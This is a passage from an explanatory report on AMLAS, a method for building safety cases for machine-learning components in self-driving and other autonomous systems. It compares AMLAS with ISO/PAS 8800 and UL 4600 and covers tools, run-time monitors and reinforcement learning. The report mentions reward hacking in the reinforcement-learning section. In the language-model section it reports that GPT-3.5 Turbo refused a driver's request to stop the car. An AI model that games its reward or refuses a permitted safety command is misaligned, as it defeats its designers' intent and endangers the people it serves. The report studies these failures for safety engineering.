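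*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) provides a better comparison. Richard Hawkins, the first-listed author of AMLAS, wrote this worked example for BSI, the British standards body. He sits on the British committee that mirrors the ISO subcommittee responsible for ISO/PAS 8800. The example uses the same stop-sign detector that Paterson and colleagues used to explain AMLAS, with the same German photographs and the same figures of 80 metres and 0.90.

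| AMLAS stage | Nearest part of ISO/PAS 8800 | Treatment in the BSI example |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Deriving AI safety requirements | Three demands on the detector |
| Requirements | AI system design | Mean average precision of at least 0.90, across stated conditions |
| Data | Data-related considerations | About 52,000 images in 43 classes, checked against five requirements |
| Learning | AI system design | A YOLO model adapted from an autonomous truck |
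| Verification | Verification and validation | Tests by people outside the development team, with added fog |
| Deployment | Integration, validation and measures during operation | Not worked through |

The same example fits both frameworks with little change, which is good evidence that a company could use AMLAS to do much of the work that ISO/PAS 8800 requires. The evidence isn't independent, because Hawkins helped to write both versions. A car engineer who learned the process from the text of the BSI document would never see the name AMLAS. If York influences the industry through people and examples like this one, citation counts will understate its influence.

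The example also retains the gap between the 0.90 figure and the three requirements on the detector, and Hawkins words one of those requirements badly. Where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame". This is meant to keep false detections below 1% of frames, but a supplier could read it as allowing them in up to 99%.

The fog test result is similarly hard to relate to real roads. The chosen model kept its score of 0.90 as artificial haze was added to the images, up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins suggests that such a result might lead the vehicle's designers to permit driving only up to a certain level of fog. To set that limit, they would need to know how far a driver can see at a haze level of 0.5, but the text doesn't give a distance.

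ISO/PAS 8800 covers more than AMLAS does once a car is on the road. It has a clause on operation, which includes collecting field data, periodically re-evaluating the safety argument, and retraining and re-approving models. But like AMLAS, it does not cover hazard analysis, which it leaves to the older car standards. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the vehicle into targets for the AI component. The paper says they have not done this for "level 3" cars, which drive themselves under some conditions but may require the driver to take over. A company that combined AMLAS with ISO/PAS 8800 would still have to find those targets elsewhere.

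ISO also marked the specification for revision in February 2026, and it plans to make *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* the first part of a series of full standards. Work began in June 2026 on a separate report about applying the current version to automotive use cases, according to *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body.

### UL 4600

The first edition of UL 4600, an American standard for products that operate without human supervision, appeared in April 2020. That was ten months before the AMLAS guidance, so that edition can't have drawn on the guidance. The two are still useful to compare because both center on a safety case.

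UL 4600 sets out the topics that the safety case for a whole product must address, including risk analysis, testing, software tools, interaction with people and the product's life cycle. It doesn't require any particular technology or design process. AMLAS is much narrower and more detailed. A company building a driverless lorry could use UL 4600 to find out that its safety case must cover machine learning, and AMLAS to construct that part of the case. UL 4600 allows companies to use other safety standards in this way but doesn't require it.

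Neither UL 4600 nor AMLAS specifies how safe a product must be. UL 4600 sets no pass mark or acceptable level of risk, and AMLAS leaves the team to choose figures such as 0.90. Even if a product covered every topic in UL 4600 and its detector had every AMLAS artefact, an assessor would still have to decide whether the risk was tolerable.

The standards also differ in what they cover after launch. In its comparison with a 2019 draft of UL 4600, the Safety Critical Systems Club describes the draft's sections on maintenance, updating the safety case and safety performance indicators. These indicators are measurements, such as the rate of missed signs, that a company keeps taking to check that its safety claims still hold. AMLAS calls for evidence that the component is safe when it goes into service, but has no stage for collecting such measurements afterwards.

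## The criticism that AMLAS is too manual and too narrow

The lack of a stage for life after launch is also one of the complaints in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, which appeared in October 2025. Six of its seven authors work at the University of Warwick and the other works at Wayve, a company that develops self-driving software. They credit AMLAS with building safety evidence into each step of development, but they make four criticisms:

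- The evidence is complex and expensive to produce.
- The process is largely conceptual and manual.
- Few tools exist to automate it.
- It concentrates on development, and doesn't fully deal with systems that go on learning or adapting in use.

The criticism that AMLAS is too manual is strongest for software that changes often. A company that retrains its driving model every month, and has to redo most of the safety case by hand each time, will either fall behind with the safety case or delay improvements. The paper's case study, on "end-to-end" driving, also raises a problem of scope. In end-to-end driving, one learned model turns sensor data into driving decisions, so the car may have no separate stop-sign detector to which a team could attach an AMLAS requirement.

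The Warwick team builds instead on Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. It requires the people writing a safety case to list "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false, and to answer each one or accept it as a remaining risk. Listing defeaters might have helped with SMIRK. If someone had written down that the autoencoder might reject people in unfamiliar clothing, the developers would have had a reason to check the construction worker's results separately.

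But the criticism of AMLAS takes up one paragraph of a literature review and includes no cost figures. The team makes very similar complaints about another framework and says that Assurance 2.0 itself lacks automation. Most of these problems seem to affect the whole field.

### The cost of the evidence

AMLAS does take a lot of work. SMIRK needed all 34 AMLAS artefacts despite its very simple driving conditions. But any credible safety case would need most of the laborious parts, such as collecting images in bad weather, checking labels and testing the finished model independently.

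The Warwick team's own method divides development into three phases and each phase into steps, then examines every step under six headings: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. That could easily produce more paperwork than AMLAS. The team has made Excel templates that software is meant to turn into diagrams, which would save time on drawing but not on testing.

AMLAS is more vulnerable to the criticism that it requires repeated work. Picardi, Hawkins and two colleagues, who all co-wrote AMLAS, acknowledge in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (2023) that a team would currently have to repeat the whole process after any change to the model.

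### What the tools automate

The University of York's free add-in for Microsoft Visio, a diagram program, partly addresses the complaint about tools. According to the university's *AMLAS Tool V1 User guide* (2022), the add-in provides ready-made pages for each stage. The user double-clicks an artefact and either links it to a file or types a description. The artefact then appears everywhere the argument refers to it, so the user enters the ML safety requirements only once, although several stages use them. The add-in also redraws the verification argument to match the number of requirements and shows what percentage of each stage is complete.

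The tool assembles a safety case without evaluating it. It counts an artefact as complete once the user has linked a file or changed the placeholder text, so a team could apparently reach 100% completion with empty files. The guide describes no function that runs a test or reads its results.

The add-in also doesn't let users create their own arguments, and according to the guide, working around the restrictions may damage the document irreparably. Export is limited. The University of York planned a fuller version for Excel and Word in the next release, but in August 2026 it was still offering version 1 from May 2022, which it calls a prototype. That version implements the older AMLAS guidance, so it doesn't match the deployment stage that Paterson and colleagues revised in 2025. A team following the revised method would have to build at least that part of the safety case elsewhere.

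Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) noted in *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists* that safety engineers have tools for building safety cases, but the data scientists responsible for the ML component seldom know how to use them. They therefore designed their framework, pyAC, to run in Python and Jupyter Notebook, a program that combines text, code and results in one document. The team, which included Richard Hawkins, came from the Fraunhofer research institute for software engineering, the machine-tool maker TRUMPF, the firm NovelSense and York.

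A claim in pyAC links to a "measure", such as finding wrong labels, and a "blueprint" gives the steps and code for carrying out that measure. In the worked example, which uses pictures of traffic signs, the code flags labels that are probably wrong, and a person checks and corrects them. The notebook records the result, the versions of the data and model, and a written conclusion about how the result supports the claim, so an outside assessor can check and repeat the work.

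So pyAC helps to produce evidence, while the Visio add-in mainly stores it. pyAC's record of versions would also partly provide the automated logs that manufacturers asked for in the NHS review. But Jöckel and colleagues demonstrated pyAC on only an excerpt of a safety case, and a person still has to decide whether the corrected data are good enough. They planned to integrate its output with AMLAS, but York's AMLAS page doesn't mention this link. The criticism of the tools is therefore mostly right. Paterson and colleagues themselves write that larger deployments will need practical toolsets.

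### Keeping a safety case valid after launch

AMLAS does cover operation after deployment. In the 2025 version, the deployment argument includes a claim that a "through-life" process will acceptably manage any violation of the deployment assumptions. Paterson and colleagues describe two kinds of monitoring. Online monitoring checks the component against its safety requirements while it runs, so that the system can switch to a backup component or a safer mode. Offline monitoring looks for wider changes that call the requirements themselves into question, such as the hazards that emerged when hospitals began using the prostate software.

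The argument pattern includes no evidence specifically for the through-life claim, and all the evidence in that part of the diagram exists before launch. A team could therefore finish its AMLAS case by promising to monitor the component, without providing any monitoring data.

Online monitoring is also hard to do. Nobody can calculate the stop-sign detector's mean average precision without knowing the right answer for every image, and a car on the road doesn't know the right answers. Picardi and colleagues suggest several indirect checks:

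- Sensors that normally agree can check one another. A farm drone's camera might have six channels, with a known probability that one channel will agree with the others.
- Objects must obey physical laws, so a pedestrian who disappears between two frames suggests a fault.
- Location can expose false detections. A 30 mph sign is unlikely on a British motorway.
- Frequent emergency stops, or frequent handovers to the driver, can warn of a problem before an accident.

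These checks are better at catching implausible detections than objects the detector misses entirely. If a car has only one camera and the detector misses a stop sign in every frame, no detection disappears between frames and no reading looks odd. The car would need a map or another source of information to reveal the mistake.

*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024), by four AMLAS authors and colleagues at York and Oxford, continues this work. A monitor that learns from data might detect patterns that a hand-written rule would miss, but it is also another ML component, so a safety case that relied on it would need evidence that it works.

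Picardi and colleagues' larger proposal, transfer assurance, is a way to update a safety case without starting again. It is named after transfer learning, in which developers keep large parts of a trained network fixed and retrain the rest on new data. A team first builds the component and its safety case with AMLAS, then sets up monitors for the conditions on which the argument depends. For a speech recogniser trained on adults, one monitor would detect children's voices. When a monitor raises an alarm, people assess the effect on the safety case. They might restrict where the system can operate, or retrain the model and repeat only the affected parts of AMLAS.

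It is hard to know which parts those are. Picardi and colleagues point out that even small changes to the data can affect a model unpredictably. A network's output can change even if its early layers stay fixed, because the retrained layers may respond differently to the same signals. A team could probably reuse its scoping work and its checks on the old data, but skipping any of the verification tests would be unwise.

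Picardi and colleagues did not yet have a strategy for partially assuring such models, or guidance on when to retrain them and when to restrict the system's use. They also left out models that keep learning in operation, so this part of the Warwick team's criticism is valid.

### AMLAS for reinforcement learning

A York team has adapted AMLAS from supervised to reinforcement learning. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, July 2025) introduced this version, AMLAS-RL, with the example of a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its destination before its energy runs out, avoid an obstacle and limit its time in eight unsafe zones.

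The scoping stage is the same as in AMLAS. It produces three requirements: the vehicle must reach its destination in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide with the obstacle in no more than 10% of missions.

The requirements stage is simpler in this example. A stop-sign detector only passes information to the rest of the car, so a team has to translate its requirements into image metrics. The delivery vehicle's model controls the vehicle's movement, so the vehicle's requirements apply directly to the model. The delivery vehicle's team only has to mark the requirements that may conflict with reaching the goal, such as avoiding an unsafe zone that the shortest route might cross.

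The data stage changes most. The model generates its own data as it acts, so a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan replace the three data sets. The usual data requirements apply to the simulator instead, which must accurately reproduce the vehicle's movement and cover the conditions the vehicle will meet. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers.

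In the learning stage, the development log must include the reward function, the formula that scores the model's behaviour. A poor formula can lead to "reward hacking", in which a model earns a high reward through unwanted behaviour. Verification must therefore test situations that might be dangerous as well as check the reward. In the deployment stage, the log of erroneous behaviour must cover sequences of states, because a single bad output may not explain a crash.

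Imrie and colleagues report these results for the vehicle:

| Test | Missions reaching the goal (at least 60%) | Average time steps in unsafe zones (limit 20) | Missions with a collision (at most 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' 1,000 missions | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| Verifiers' 500 random missions | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Verifiers' 250 missions starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
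| Mathematical model based on 5,000 missions | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

The vehicle fails two requirements when it starts near the obstacle, and Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the data stage. They describe the deployment stage but don't carry it out. Independent testing exposed a weakness that the developers' tests had missed, which is to the method's credit.

The passes are less convincing. The developers' result of 60.2% is only two missions above the minimum, and in 1,000 missions chance could easily move the figure by three percentage points. The limit on unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the results are averages, so a vehicle that averages 16 time steps could still exceed 20 in many missions.

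Two of the printed formulas also probably contain misprints. The first should require the vehicle to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, but it uses the code for a collision, so as printed it requires a collision in at least 60% of them. The second, the reward formula, subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward crashing. The vehicle avoids the obstacle in most missions, so the software presumably had the right versions. AMLAS requires a justification that formal properties match the intended requirement, and a careful reviewer of that justification should catch the first mistake.

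Imrie and colleagues plan to repeat the example with a physical robot. They also describe a 2024 safety case for a reinforcement-learning component on the Quanser QCar, a physical vehicle platform. Its developers used only three AMLAS stages, and only after the component existed.

### Language models

In a footnote, Paterson and colleagues say that AMLAS is primarily concerned with traditional ML components, not generative models such as large language models. They don't mention language models in their list of planned extensions.

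Carmakers' limited access to the training process is a large part of the problem. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins, Habli and colleagues, 2026), a paper from York and Jaguar Land Rover, explains that carmakers usually have to use a general-purpose model that an AI company has already trained. A carmaker could require the supplier of a purpose-built detector to follow a method such as AMLAS from data collection onwards, but it has much less control over how an AI company trains a general-purpose model.

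The team tested four language models in Talk2Drive, an open-source system for controlling a car by voice. One model transcribes the driver's speech, and a language model then chooses a script for the car to execute. The researchers spoke 30 commands into a laptop and found several dangerous failures:

- The fastest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, took 1.8 seconds on average from speech to action. A car at 70 mph travels about 57 metres in that time.
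- Gemini 3 Flash Preview took up to 105 seconds.
- GPT-3.5 Turbo refused a request to stop the car.
- The driver's request to slow down and move to the right lane reached Claude Opus 4.5 as an empty transcript, and the model chose a move to the left lane.

Feakins and colleagues present these results as proof that such failures can happen, not as an estimate of how often they do. The models chose the same script as a simple keyword rule 57% to 70% of the time, but this doesn't measure their accuracy because the rule is sometimes wrong. For example, it picks a lane change when the driver asks the car to speed up.

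The team also drew up a safety argument for one hazard, delayed steering, and marked parts of it as incomplete. The argument doesn't follow the six AMLAS stages, but some of them could still be useful. Choosing from a short list of driving scripts is a defined task, so a carmaker could scope it, set limits on delays and wrong choices, test the model independently and check it in the car. The carmaker couldn't complete the data and learning stages without the AI company's records, and it couldn't easily prove that its test commands were absent from the training data.

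That would leave a safety case that depended heavily on tests of the finished model. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise existing safety cases for frontier AI for this reason in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in tests. For a language model, the equivalent evidence would include decisions about training methods that limit dangerous capabilities. The AMLAS data and learning stages have a similar purpose. Safety cases for language models therefore need more of the emphasis on development that the Warwick team counts as a weakness of AMLAS.

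In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), from the Australian research agency CSIRO and the University of Ottawa, reviewed 112 studies and designed new safety-case templates. Traditional safety cases start from a specification, but developers often discover what a generative model can do only after training it. The templates therefore allow claims about a model's capabilities, and arguments that a system is no worse than what it replaces. The paper's case study is a government system for evaluating tenders, where there may be no agreed right answer to test against.

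Such a comparison is only as reliable as its baseline, and Lee and colleagues note that many existing systems and human processes were never formally certified. They also warn that a supplier may update a language model outside the control of the company using it. This would be difficult to handle with transfer assurance, because its analysis begins only when a monitor or a person notices a change.

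### Questions the AMLAS authors leave open

Paterson and colleagues list three questions they haven't answered, including how to define precise metrics for ML safety requirements. The 0.90 figure for stop signs is an example of this problem. They also advise testers to choose difficult cases for the verification data, so the resulting score doesn't estimate how often the detector will fail on an ordinary drive, and a team can't convert it directly back into missed signs per 1,000 miles.

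They also ask how to justify data requirements on safety grounds. AMLAS calls for enough images of fog but doesn't specify how many. For test data, statistics can help set the number. If the detector misses no signs in about 3,000 independent foggy images, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 1,000 in those conditions. Successive frames from one video would not count as independent. There is no comparable rule for how many foggy images a model needs in training.

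The remaining question is how to monitor whether the requirements and the verification evidence stay valid throughout the system's life. Picardi and colleagues suggest that a moisture sensor could warn when fog is thicker than the detector can handle, which would show when the evidence from the fog tests no longer applies. But the sensor couldn't show whether the requirement was still valid. For example, if the tolerable number of missed signs came from a comparison with human drivers, and the public later expected more of self-driving cars, the detector would still meet the limit, but the limit would be outdated. Nothing on the car would detect this, and Paterson and colleagues leave the ongoing review of hazards and risks to the safety process for the whole system.
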